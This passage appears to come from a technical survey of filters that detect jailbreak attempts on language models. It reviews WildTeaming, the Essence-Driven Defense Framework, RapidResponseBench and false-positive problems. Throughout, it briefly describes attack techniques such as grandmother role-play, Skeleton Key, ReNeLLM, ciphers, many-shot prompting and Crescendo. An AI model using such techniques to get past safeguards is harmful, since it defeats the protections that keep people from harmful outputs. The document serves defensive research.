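In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) looked for attack techniques that ordinary users had invented without being asked. They took single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Many of these were undisguised requests. To remove them, the researchers gave every prompt to a small model with light safety training and kept those whose answers a safety classifier labelled harmful, which left about 16,850 prompts.

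They read around 200 of these themselves, then listed and defined 35 techniques, which they call tactics. For each prompt in the whole set, GPT-4 then extracted the plain request, listed the known tactics it could find, and named and defined any new ones, quoting the passage where each occurred. It found 105,438 instances of tactics, an average of 6.26 per prompt.

Most of these tactics were repeats under different names, so Jiang and colleagues embedded their definitions rather than their names and merged them at a similarity threshold of 0.75, which left 5,688 clusters. LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts alone gave 2,526 clusters and WildChat prompts alone gave 3,903, so the two sources shared only about 740, if the clustering treated them alike. A third source of conversations would probably have added many more clusters.

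The count is less reliable than it looks, because grouping different techniques together makes it too low and defining one technique in dissimilar words makes it too high. For example, one cluster that Jiang and colleagues print is about role-play as a rule-breaking character, but it also contains a tactic of threatening the model's existence, which is surely a different technique. GPT-4 also listed what the prompts contained without testing what made them work. The 35 seed tactics include asking politely and adding irrelevant instructions about style. Such features may help an attack or may just happen to be there, and a filter would work poorly if it learned to treat politeness as suspicious.

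In the second half of the method, WildTeaming rewrites plain harmful requests with randomly drawn tactics. One classifier then discards rewrites that have drifted from the original request, and another discards those that have become harmless. Jiang and colleagues used between two and seven tactics per request to build WildJailbreak, a public training set with four parts:

| | Plain | Disguised |
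|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 50,050 | 82,728 |
| Harmless requests | 50,050 | 78,706 |

The disguised harmless requests use the same tactics, so that a model trained on the set doesn't learn to refuse everything that looks like a jailbreak.

Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model, once with general training data only and once with 200,000 WildJailbreak examples added. The added examples reduced the attack success rate from 71.0% to 1.7% on new disguised requests from the same pipeline, and from 66.0% to 14.0% on a separate set of jailbreak templates written by people. The safety training carried over to attacks from another source, but those attacks still succeeded about eight times as often as the ones from the same pipeline. These results are for a model's own refusals, and some of the templates probably used tactics that WildTeaming had already collected.

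### The Essence-Driven Defense Framework

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, use descriptions of attack strategies inside the filter, whereas WildTeaming used its descriptions to write training data. They call the description of an attack's strategy its "essence", and their system the Essence-Driven Defense Framework.

Before the filter goes into use, a language model reads each known attack, lists the strategies in it, and combines them into a summary of at most 150 characters. The summary of the grandmother play might be "invents a family scene in which one character passes private information to another". A language model then checks that the summary isn't a refusal, that the listed strategies occur in the attack, that the summary follows from them, and that it describes a general method without the harmful details. The system stores the embeddings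 of the summaries that pass.

When a user sends a request, the same process runs on it:

1. A language model summarises the strategies in the request.
2. The system embeds this summary and computes its cosine similarity to every stored one.
3. If any similarity exceeds 0.5, the system retrieves the five closest summaries together with the attacks they came from.
4. A language model reads the request and the retrieved examples and decides whether what the user actually wants is harmful. If nothing exceeded 0.5, the system classifies the request without examples.

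The last step matters because harmless requests use the same strategies. Xiang and colleagues give their summarising model several worked examples, including an innocent role-play about a medieval blacksmith. The summary of that role-play mentions a fictitious scenario and an assigned personality, much as the summary of an attack would. Their instructions for the final judgement forbid blocking a request merely because it shares a strategy with an attack. The system therefore uses the strategy to retrieve examples and decides whether to block the request based on its payload.

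For their tests they took attacks from online communities and from WildTeaming's data. They then rewrote these originals with eight published attack methods, including translation, ciphers and nested stories, to produce a set of variations. The harmless test requests were deliberately difficult, either because they sounded dangerous or because they had the same disguises as the attacks. With Qwen-Plus as the protected model, these were the averages:

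| Defence | Attack success, originals | Attack success, variations | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence-Driven Defense Framework | 5.82% | 5.71% | 2.18% |
| Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier | 55.00% | 42.40% | 8.30% |
| Intention Analysis, in which the model first analyses the user's intent | 12.58% | 25.41% | 34.89% |
| Self-Reminder, which adds safety reminders to the prompt | 16.37% | 36.59% | 12.46% |

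More attacks also succeeded, on both sets, against the four rapid-response filters that Xiang and colleagues re-tested.

The framework did about equally well on originals and variations, whereas the variations succeeded roughly twice as often as the originals against Intention Analysis and Self-Reminder. That is good evidence that summaries still work when attacks are reworded. But the system made its summaries from the originals, so the 5.82% measures how well it recognises attacks it has already stored, an advantage Llama Guard didn't have. The variations all keep the techniques of the originals they came from. Even the added disguises weren't entirely new to the system, because its instructions list translation, encryption and reversed words as strategies to look for. Neither figure measures performance on held-out techniques, which the developer would have to keep out of both the stored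 summaries and the instructions.

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can't defend against attacks whose essence isn't yet in its database, and propose adding new ones as they appear. This is slightly too pessimistic, since the final model may still detect an unfamiliar attack without examples. They also used the system to protect an older model, Vicuna-7B, against two automated attack generators, and neither succeeded. However, one of them had succeeded only 12% of the time without a defence, and both started from prompts in the researchers' own dataset.

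In another experiment, the system skipped the final judgement and blocked any request whose closest match exceeded the threshold. Attack success on the variations rose to 35.41% and false positives rose to 36.29%, so a similar strategy alone is a bad reason to block a request. When the system kept the judgement but embedded the raw texts instead of summaries, attack success was 21.55% and false positives were 22.07%, so the summaries help it find useful examples.

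The results also depend heavily on the language model. With two smaller models in place of Qwen-Plus, about a quarter of attacks succeeded, more than four times as many as with Qwen-Plus, although Xiang and colleagues call the increase slight. Retrieving three examples instead of five raised the false positive rate from 2.18% to 7.55%, and retrieving seven raised it to 10.21%. The number of examples may therefore need retuning whenever the traffic changes. The method also needs two language model calls per request before the protected model starts to answer, which is a lot for an input filter.

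### What a summary loses

Rare attacks are the easiest to lose. Jiang and colleagues found that even their 20 largest clusters made up only a small fraction of all the tactics, so a developer who summarised only the large groups would discard most of the variety. Some clustering algorithms leave out rare attacks automatically. HDBSCAN forms groups only where embeddings are dense and treats the rest as noise. In Damianakis and Psounis's work, it excluded 70% of the templates with their uninstructed model and 81% with another model. K-means keeps rare attacks but puts them in groups where they don't belong, so the summary describes the majority of the group.

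A technique that is rare in a corpus may be common among attackers. Damianakis and Psounis compared their templates with entries from a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adjust to its defences. Obfuscation, which hides an instruction from inspection, appeared in 5% of the templates and 69% of the sampled entries. Most contest entries failed, so the comparison shows what attackers try against a live defence rather than what works, but it is still a reason not to drop a group just because it is small. An attack that fits no group may also be the first example of a new technique, so a developer might score live traffic for novelty.

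Combinations are harder to summarise than single techniques. The templates contained 33 techniques in 631 different combinations, or about seven templates per combination. If each attack can belong to only one group, the developer must either create hundreds of tiny groups or group each combination by its most obvious technique. WildTeaming avoids this choice by splitting each attack into its tactics, but it then recombines them at random, so two tactics that worked only together will rarely appear together again. Combinations are also hard to fit into a 150-character summary. An attack with six tactics, about the average in WildTeaming's data, leaves 25 characters, or roughly four words, for each tactic.

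Finally, a summary can lose the detail that made the attack work, as "ask for fiction" does with the grandmother play. That summary would pass all four of Xiang and colleagues' checks, but it fits any request for a story. It would also poorly match an attack that kept the dictation and dropped the fiction. Xiang and colleagues limit this loss by storing each original attack with its summary, so that the final model can read both. But the system chooses which originals to retrieve by comparing summaries, so it may never retrieve an attack whose summary lacks the decisive detail.

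## From a group of attacks to a blocked region

To turn a limited number of example attacks into a blocked region that contains an unlimited number of texts, a developer has to choose a kind of boundary. That choice largely determines which other texts the system blocks.

Suppose the bakery has collected twenty plays in which a grandmother dictates the lemon cake recipe. One filter might block every text in which "grandmother" appears shortly before "recipe". Another might block every text whose embedding is close to those of the plays. Both would block all twenty plays, but one could block a play about an uncle, or a harmless question about somebody's grandmother, that the other allows.

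### Text patterns

The simplest boundary is a text pattern. The developer writes a regular expression, a formula that matches a set of strings, and the filter blocks any input containing a match. For example, an expression could match "grandmother" followed within ten words by "recipe". The blocked region is then every text, on any subject and of any length, that contains such a passage.

A keyword filter blocks unseen attacks only if they reuse the wording of known ones. An attacker who writes "nan" instead of "grandmother" gets through, and so does one who writes in Spanish, while a customer who asks "Is this your grandmother's recipe?" gets blocked. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) calls keyword rules brittle for this reason. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that collecting more rules doesn't help against an attack with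 a new form, because it matches none of them. But keyword filters take very little computation to run, and a developer can see exactly why one blocked something.

Language models can write the patterns. Peng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a regular expression for every known attack and every generated variation. A program checked that each expression matched its attack and none of a fixed set of harmless prompts, and the model had up to five tries. The filter blocked any input that matched at least one expression. Each new expression can only enlarge the blocked region, so a filter that keeps growing will wrongly block more harmless inputs over time unless someone removes old expressions.

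### Distance to known attacks

A developer can instead measure how far an input's embedding is from the known attacks and block inputs that are close. For example, three attacks might have the two-number embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their centre, *c*, is their average, (1/3, 1/3). The attack at (0, 0) is 0.471 from the centre and the other two are 0.745 from it, so a circle around *c* with a radius of about 0.745 just covers all three. In the notation used earlier, the score is *f*(*x*) = −‖*x* − *c*‖, the negative of the distance to the centre, and the threshold *t* is about −0.745.

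Three new inputs then arrive:

| Input | Embedding | Distance from centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation of a known attack | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.54 | Blocked |
| Harmless request | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.58 | Wrongly blocked |
| Attack with a new technique | (4, 3) | 4.53 | Let through |

Changing the radius doesn't fix these mistakes. A radius of 0.56 would let the harmless request through and still catch the variation, but it would miss two of the three known attacks. Catching the new technique would require a radius of 4.53, which would multiply the circle's area by 37. With embeddings of ten numbers instead of two, the same increase in radius would multiply the volume by about 69 million, and real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Most of the extra space is unrelated to the new attack, because the circle grows in every direction and nothing about the three known attacks shows that the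 next one will be at (4, 3).

Measuring the distance to the nearest known attack, instead of to the centre, gives a region made of small overlapping circles. This suits groups with irregular shapes, but it does worse here. The attack nearest to the variation is (1, 0), at a distance of 0.63, and the harmless request is only 0.22 from that same attack. Any radius large enough to catch the variation also blocks the harmless request. Xiang and colleagues found both kinds of error when they blocked requests based only on the closest match.

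Blocking by distance works much better if the developer first retrains the embedding model to push harmful and harmless texts apart. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) did this, then compared two ways of drawing the boundary. One used only the distance to prototypes, which are points that stand for groups of examples, and the other trained a classifier on the retrained embeddings. The distance method was less accurate by 0.30 percentage points on each of two benchmarks and by 1.76 points on a third. So once an embedding separates the two classes well, the shape of the boundary may matter little. But the embedding model also learned that separation from examples, so attacks that use a new technique may still land among the harmless texts.

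Distance can also be used to flag inputs that are unlike any known attack. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tested such a monitor on eleven unseen attack methods. The farther a method lay from the nearest known source of attacks, the more often the monitor flagged it as new, with a correlation of 0.98. Attacks close to a known source were hard to identify as new, but an ordinary distance filter is most likely to block those attacks, so the two could complement each other. The monitor sends suspicious prompts for further checks, which is wiser than blocking them outright because unusual harmless requests also lie far from every known attack.

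### A straight line through embedding space

A circle can be drawn from attacks alone, but a straight line also requires harmless examples. Logistic regression places the line so that most attacks fall on one side and most harmless texts on the other. With more than two numbers, the boundary is a flat surface instead of a line. Everything on the attack side is blocked, however far it is from any known attack.

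Whether the filter blocks the new technique at (4, 3) then depends heavily on the harmless examples. Suppose they cluster around (−2, −2). A line halfway between them and the three known attacks is *x* + *y* = −2. The filter blocks every point whose two numbers add up to more than −2, including the new technique, whose numbers add up to 7. Now suppose the harmless examples cluster around (3, 3). The halfway line is *x* + *y* = 3.5, the filter blocks every point below it, and the new technique gets through. The known attacks are the same in both cases. A linear filter may therefore catch a new technique by luck, because the technique happens to differ from ordinary traffic in the same direction as the known attacks.

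A straight line also can't separate some groups of attacks from harmless requests. For example, no line can block the three known attacks and the variation while letting through the harmless request at (0.9, 0.2), because that request lies inside the four-sided shape whose corners are those four attacks. Longer embeddings make it easier to find a boundary that separates attacks from harmless requests, but also easier to find one that fits only the training examples.

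Developers can draw the same kind of boundary through the protected model's internal activations, as Cunningham and colleagues do with linear probes. Kadali and Papalexakis compressed internal activations into a small set of numbers for a lightweight classifier, then used it to identify the layers where attacks and harmless prompts differed most. When they skipped those layers in a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, they stopped 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. They suggest adding more kinds of attack to improve coverage, so this boundary also depends on the examples used to build it.

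### A fine-tuned classifier

Fine-tuning a language model to classify inputs allows a boundary of almost any shape, because training changes how the model represents the text as well as where the boundary lies. The model also starts with a lot of knowledge. Before it is trained on any attacks, it can represent "grandmother", "nan" and the Spanish "abuela" in similar ways, so a few examples may be enough to cover wordings that aren't among them.

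The drawback of a fine-tuned classifier is that nobody can inspect its blocked region directly. A developer can read a regular expression or calculate a radius, but has to test the classifier to find its boundary. On unfamiliar inputs, the classifier can block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. Ming and colleagues report both errors in a filter sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Before they retrained it, the filter blocked 97% of harmful role-play requests, but also 67% of harmless ones. It caught only 43% of harmful requests related to gambling, which its training had not covered.

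A general-purpose safety classifier can also miss a familiar harmful request when its form changes. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested Llama Guard, Meta's fine-tuned filter, on three published attack methods. The filter detected 50% of attacks that used a template, 20% of those embedded in computer code and 12% of those in an encoded format. These methods leave the underlying request unchanged, so the filter's training on forbidden subjects evidently did not enable it to recognise those subjects in every form.

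### A model shown similar past attacks

A language model can also judge new inputs without retraining if the system shows it similar attacks from a store of known ones, as the Essence-Driven Defense Framework does. Adding a new attack to the store updates the filter immediately. The examples help only if the system finds relevant ones and the model applies them correctly to the new input.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, tested both steps. Their system shows the examples to the protected model, each paired with a refusal, so it changes what the model refuses instead of adding a separate filter. They first tested a fixed set of examples on Skeleton Key, a technique that asks the model to label harmful answers with a warning instead of refusing. Attacks succeeded 53.4% of the time without a defence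 and 40.6% with the fixed examples. The rate was 42.5% with examples of another disguise, ReNeLLM, so refusals of one technique evidently did little against another.

The system nearly always retrieved examples of the right technique, even though the store held only 8 to 16 examples of Skeleton Key or ReNeLLM among up to 50,000 other prompts. This is surprising because ordinary embeddings often group attacks by payload. Retrieval may have worked well because both techniques surround the payload with a lot of similar text.

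With 100 stored examples per technique, average attack success across the three protected models fell from 53.4% to 20.4% for Skeleton Key and from 58.3% to 9.7% for ReNeLLM. But Skeleton Key still succeeded 32.6% of the time against one of the models, Qwen, compared with 42.9% without a defence. Even when the system finds the right examples, a model may not use them well. The stored examples and the test attacks used the same techniques, so the experiment measures how quickly the system adapts once somebody has found an attack.

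Ming and colleagues say that systems of this kind generalise weakly even to variations of the attacks they have stored. In the two-dimensional example, a request at (4, 3) would retrieve the attack at (1, 0) only because it is the nearest of the three, and that attack might not help the model at all.

### RapidResponseBench

Peng and colleagues compared most of these boundaries directly in RapidResponseBench, a benchmark they published in 2024. It simulates a developer who sees a few successful attacks of each type and has to block the rest. They protected three language models, GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B, with Llama Guard 2 as the input filter, and attacked them with six known strategies. They also prepared an altered version of each strategy, to imitate attackers who change their method after a developer blocks it:

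| Strategy | Original version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacker model revises the request until it works | Also translates, misspells or scrambles words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks for a warning in place of a refusal | Also asks for an opening phrase of agreement |
| Many-shot | Opens with many examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
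| Crescendo | Leads up to the subject over several messages | Also encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Uses a Caesar cipher or character codes | Uses Morse code |

For each attack strategy, Peng and colleagues built a training set, a test set and a set of altered attacks, each from 100 harmful requests, with no request in more than one set. They gave the defences between 1 and 25 successful attacks per strategy. A language model then tried 1,000 times per strategy to imitate those attacks with other payloads. Some imitations were poor. For example, one of the ciphered ones they print decodes to a rather vague question about network access.

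They used the observed attacks, the imitations and harmless prompts from WildChat to build five defences:

- regular expressions, written as described above
- logistic regression on embeddings, with each harmless prompt counting five times as much as an attack
- Llama Guard 2 with the five most similar attacks in its prompt
- Llama Guard 2 fine-tuned on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and as many harmless prompts
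- a short text, added to the user's prompt, that reminds the protected model of its principles

The added text leaves the decision to refuse with the protected model, so it isn't a filter. After fine-tuning Llama Guard 2, the researchers reset its threshold so that the system refused as many inputs in the training set as before. Otherwise the filter might have caught more attacks just by blocking more inputs of every kind.

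The fine-tuned filter did best. After seeing one example of each strategy, it reduced attack success by 99.6% on the original strategies and by 93.6% on the altered ones. This left 0.4% of the successes on the original strategies and 6.4% on the altered ones, a 16-fold difference. That ratio is imprecise because, with 100 test requests per strategy and model, 0.4% of the original successes is at most about seven attacks.

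Regular expressions also did well on the original strategies, with attack success falling more than fifteenfold after one example. But on the altered attacks, the effectiveness of regular expressions and the embedding classifier fell considerably more than that of the two versions of Llama Guard. This may be because a pattern written for a Caesar cipher wouldn't be expected to match Morse code, whereas Llama Guard already had some training in recognising harmful requests. Altering an attack didn't always make it harder to stop, since the added text sometimes worked better on altered attacks than on the originals.

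All five defences also refused more harmless WildChat prompts than before. The increase was smallest for the fine-tuned filter, but Peng and colleagues point out that its training included WildChat prompts and that Llama Guard 2's original training probably didn't. This may partly explain the filter's low refusal rate.

### What the generated variations added

In a further experiment, Peng and colleagues varied the number of imitations while keeping to one observed attack per strategy. Without imitations, original and altered attacks succeeded against the fine-tuned filter 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 attempted imitations per strategy, the average fell to about 1.3%. They kept the size of the training set constant by repeating the attacks they had, so the gain came from the variety of the examples rather than their number.

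A likely reason is that a filter trained on one attack repeated a thousand times can't distinguish the features that matter from those that don't. If its only example is the grandmother play, then the grandmother, the cake and the dictation all predict an attack equally well. In a thousand plays about different secrets, the cake no longer reliably predicts an attack, so the filter has to use what the plays have in common.

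More imitations roughly halved attack success against the regular expressions and the embedding classifier, but barely reduced it for the added text. Using a better model to write the imitations made a large difference only for the fine-tuned filter. Attack success against that filter fell by about 40% between the weakest and the strongest model, though not steadily. The choice of boundary therefore limits how much a developer gains from a larger corpus.

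Anthropic, where several of the benchmark's creators worked, has since adopted the general idea. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes one way the company can repair its defences quickly, which is to generate synthetic jailbreaks that resemble newly discovered ones and train a new classifier on them.

### What "out-of-distribution" meant

Peng and colleagues call the altered attacks "out-of-distribution", which usually means unlike the training data. They clearly define the term as an unseen variant of an observed strategy, but a reader who knows only the 93.6% figure could easily think it measures performance on new kinds of attack. Every defence had seen at least one example of each of the six strategies. In the two-dimensional example, the altered attacks correspond to the variation at (0.8, 0.6), or to a point slightly further out, and nothing in the benchmark corresponds to the new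 technique at (4, 3).

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) uses "novel" in a stricter sense. It trains a detector on every type of jailbreak except one, tests it on the missing type, and repeats this for five types. The same test on RapidResponseBench would remove every cipher from the training data and then test the filter on ciphers. A filter that learned to recognise encoded text from a Caesar cipher might do well on Morse code, but it might fail if it had never seen any encoded text.

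The benchmark also used fixed sets of attacks, so attackers could not adapt to the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how a developer responds to new attacks may design attacks to exploit that response.

### The 2025 re-test

Xiang and colleagues re-tested four of the five defences against their own Essence-Driven Defense Framework. They used the same protected model, originals and variations as in their tests of the framework itself:

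| Defence | Attack success, originals | Attack success, variations | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 46.03% | 65.15% | 8.71% |
| Embedding classifier | 36.40% | 44.69% | 12.27% |
| Llama Guard with similar attacks | 71.47% | 80.26% | 1.90% |
| Text added to the prompt | 9.93% | 60.51% | 19.75% |

These results are far worse than those of Peng and colleagues. The added text had sometimes done better on altered attacks, but here it let through six times as many altered attacks as original ones. Llama Guard with similar attacks had the lowest false positive rate of the four, but apparently only because it blocked very little.

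The size of the changes explains part of the difference. Most altered versions in RapidResponseBench change one feature of an attack, whereas Xiang and colleagues translated whole attacks into languages such as Thai and Swahili, encrypted them, reversed them or rewrote them as programming tasks. These changes leave little of the original wording for a regular expression to match.

But larger changes can't explain why the defences also failed on many of the originals. The originals were probably harder to cover. RapidResponseBench has six strategies, most of which generate attacks by a fixed procedure, so a training attack and a test attack made with the same strategy can share much of their text. Xiang and colleagues' originals came partly from online communities, where people use many techniques and combine them freely. A defence that needs several examples of each technique would have had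 far fewer to learn from.

Other differences make it hard to say how much each of these causes contributed. The two teams protected different models and judged success differently. Peng and colleagues mainly report reductions in attack success relative to the unprotected system, while Xiang and colleagues report the share of attacks that succeeded. A defence can greatly reduce attack success and still let many attacks through if nearly all of them worked beforehand. Xiang and colleagues were also comparing rival defences with their own, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its competitors.

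Most importantly, they left out the fine-tuned filter, the strongest defence in RapidResponseBench. Their results are good evidence that patterns, simple embedding classifiers and retrieved examples can do much worse on a more varied set of attacks, but don't show that a fine-tuned filter would have done equally badly.

### A fine-tuned filter on attacks from another source

Ming and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. Between April and June 2026, they retrained Sangfor's filter in six rounds, each aimed at one new threat that had got past the filter in real traffic. Three were techniques (rewriting requests in classical Chinese, using role-play, and disguising requests in mathematical symbols) and three were kinds of forbidden content. For each round, they generated about 4,000 harmful and harmless training texts from at least 30 examples.

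They tested the filter on real traffic, and also on attacks that they reproduced from published methods using the same three techniques. The training data contained no attacks from those published methods, so a filter that had merely learned the style of Sangfor's own traffic should have done badly on them. Their measure is F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a filter misses attacks and also when it blocks harmless inputs:

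| Technique, reproduced attacks | Before the first round | Just before its own round | After its own round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 74.84 | 74.84 | 93.96 |
| Role-play | 82.18 | 88.63 | 97.97 |
| Mathematical symbols | 71.47 | 77.30 | 92.36 |

So the fine-tuned filter also worked on attacks from another source, as long as they used a technique it had trained on. Two of these tests may have been fairly easy, though. Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a smaller public filter without this training, scored 97.78 on the role-play attacks and 90.23 on the mathematical ones. It scored only 56.32 on the classical Chinese attacks, so the fine-tuned filter's improvement there is more impressive.

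The scores for mathematical symbols, the last technique to get its own training round, also give a rough idea of how far the boundary extends beyond known techniques. On real traffic, the filter initially scored 57.95. Five rounds of training on two other techniques and three kinds of content raised the score to 68.67, and one round on mathematical symbols raised it to 97.00. Training on other threats helped a little, but the filter needed examples of this technique to block it reliably.

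## Harmless requests inside the blocked region

A developer who worries about unseen attacks could lower the threshold *t* so that the filter blocks anything even slightly similar to a known attack. The larger blocked region would contain some attacks that nobody has found yet, but also more harmless requests, which vastly outnumber attacks in real traffic.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests and 100 of them are attacks. A filter that catches 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% blocks 95 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the requests it blocks are attacks. Even with a false positive rate ten times lower, attacks make up under 9% of what it blocks:

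| False positive rate | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks as a share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 48.7% |

In general, let *p* be the share of requests that are attacks (the base rate), *d* the share of attacks that the filter catches, and *q* its false positive rate. The share of blocked requests that are attacks is then

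pd / (pd + (1 − p)q)

When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on how *q* compares with *p*, and raising *d* from 95% to 100% hardly changes it. Axelsson made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits its performance.

Now suppose the developer lowers the threshold to catch the five attacks the filter missed, and the false positive rate rises from 1% to 2%. Even if the filter catches all five, it blocks another 9,999 harmless requests, about 2,000 for each extra attack caught. That might be acceptable if the attackers wanted help with a biological weapon, but not if they wanted something harmless. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) adds that false positives interrupt people's work and reduce their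 trust in the filter.

The table also assumes that the filter keeps catching 95% of attacks as its false positive rate falls, but raising the threshold to lower that rate lets more attacks through. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) compared prompt injection filters at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The paper's filter caught 65.3% of the attacks in its test set, and Meta's PromptGuard caught 9.4%. At those rates, the PromptShield filter would block about 65 of the 100 attacks in the example, along with 1,000 harmless requests.

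False positives also accumulate when an AI agent, a model that uses software tools, works through a task with many steps. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested filters that screen everything an agent's tools return, such as emails and calendar entries. ProtectAI v2, a public filter, wrongly flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs. One flag can stop a whole task, so the filter would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, a task with 50 tool outputs would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

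### How a filter learns the wrong feature

False positives affect some users more than others. Suppose 80 of every 100 attacks in the bakery's corpus are requests for a play, but only 1 of every 100 harmless examples is. If the developer trains the filter on equal numbers of attacks and harmless examples, 80 of every 81 requests for a play in the training data are attacks, so the filter can do well in training just by detecting requests for plays. If the same proportions hold among the million live requests, 80 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests are for a play, so less than 1% of requests for a play are attacks.

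Any feature that is more common in the attacks than in the harmless examples can become a marker in this way, including a foreign language, the word "ignore" or the vocabulary of computer security. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, write the condition as

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

Here φ(*x*) is a surface feature of the input, *z* is its label (attack or harmless), and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much information one variable gives about another. When the surface feature gives much more information about the label than the user's intent does, a filter can fit its training examples without detecting intent.

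Even the position of a text can become a marker of an attack. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and gave it to a version of Llama 3 trained with a method called StruQ to resist prompt injection. It refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. Without that training, the model refused 0.5% and 4%, respectively. StruQ changes the model instead of adding a filter, but it also relies on examples of attacks, and injected instructions often come after the genuine task.

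### Trigger words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure how often filters block harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. One example of this mistake is ProtectAI v2 classifying a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code as an attack. To build the set, they looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in prompt injections than in harmless prompts, then removed irrelevant ones with the help of a language model and three people with security expertise. A language model then wrote 339 harmless prompts, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words.

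They compared several filters, including their own, InjecGuard:

| Filter | NotInject prompts wrongly blocked | Other harmless prompts wrongly blocked | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Li and Liu compare the NotInject results with random guessing, which would get 50% right. That is a poor comparison because NotInject contains no attacks, so a filter that never blocked anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 got a nearly perfect score, but it missed 72% of attacks. PromptGuard blocked most harmless prompts whether or not they contained trigger words, so those words were only part of its problem.

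Li and colleagues tested the effect of the words more directly by removing them from the 113 prompts that each contained three. ProtectAI v2's false positive rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, and the rate for Prompt Guard 2, PromptGuard's successor, fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. But a filter from the company Deepset still blocked 86.7% of the prompts, down from 87.6%.

Some newer filters do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard blocked none of the prompts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. The rates for Granite, another recent filter, were 1.8% and 10.6%. The test set has been public since 2024, though, so developers have had time to tune their filters to it.

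Adding attacks to a corpus can make a filter block more harmless requests. While developing InjecGuard, Li and Liu noticed that their training data contained few attacks in formats such as emails, spreadsheets and web pages, so they added 435 generated ones. The filter then caught 76.0% of attacks, up from 70.2%, but it also wrongly blocked 35.7% of NotInject prompts, up from 24.8%.

### Security vocabulary and role-play

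In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested filters on harmless prompts about subjects such as computer security and system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model. They chose 872 of these prompts by topic from public collections and wrote another 600 to resemble attacks. The most accurate of the three filters they trained wrongly blocked 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31.4% of those from the public collections and 48.1% of those they wrote. Even if all the harmless requests were ordinary ones, only 7% of the requests it blocked would be attacks if 1 request in 1,000 were an attack.

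The simplest filter tested scores a prompt by its individual words and word pairs, so it was possible to see which ones mattered. "Disregard", "guidelines" and "hidden" all raised the score. The filter gave 0.85 out of 1 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks, so it would have blocked someone trying to make a model safer.

Role-play and similar framings also led to false positives. Among the prompts from public collections, the most accurate filter blocked 59.1% of those that assigned the model a character, set up an imaginary situation or told it to run a command, compared with 24.7% of the rest.

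Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because about a third of the harmless security-related prompts scored above 0.9. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for all three filters, and no filter could block fewer than 10% of the prompts from public collections while keeping an F1 score of at least 95 out of 100 on the ordinary test set. These prompts are harder than typical traffic, so the rates don't predict a filter's overall error rate. But a filter with a low average false positive rate could still be nearly useless to people who work in computer security.

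### Paired harmless examples

One remedy is to pair each attack in the filter's training data with a harmless request that has the same form or topic but a different purpose. The bakery might pair the play in which a grandmother dictates the secret recipe with one in which she dictates a birthday letter, or with a question about how long lemon cake keeps. If plays make up 80% of both the attacks and the harmless examples, the filter can't use that form to tell them apart and has to rely on something else. WildTeaming's disguised harmless requests serve this purpose, and Sangfor's retraining also used paired data.

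Li and Liu used a related method that starts from the filter's mistakes. They gave the filter every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time, and recorded which ones it classified as attacks, since none of them is an attack by itself. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts containing those words, and retrained the filter from scratch with the texts included. The share of NotInject prompts it wrongly blocked fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks it caught rose slightly. A general method for discouraging such shortcuts reduced wrong blocking about as much, but the filter then caught only 65.5% of attacks instead of 76.0%, probably because trigger words are real, though weak, evidence of an attack.

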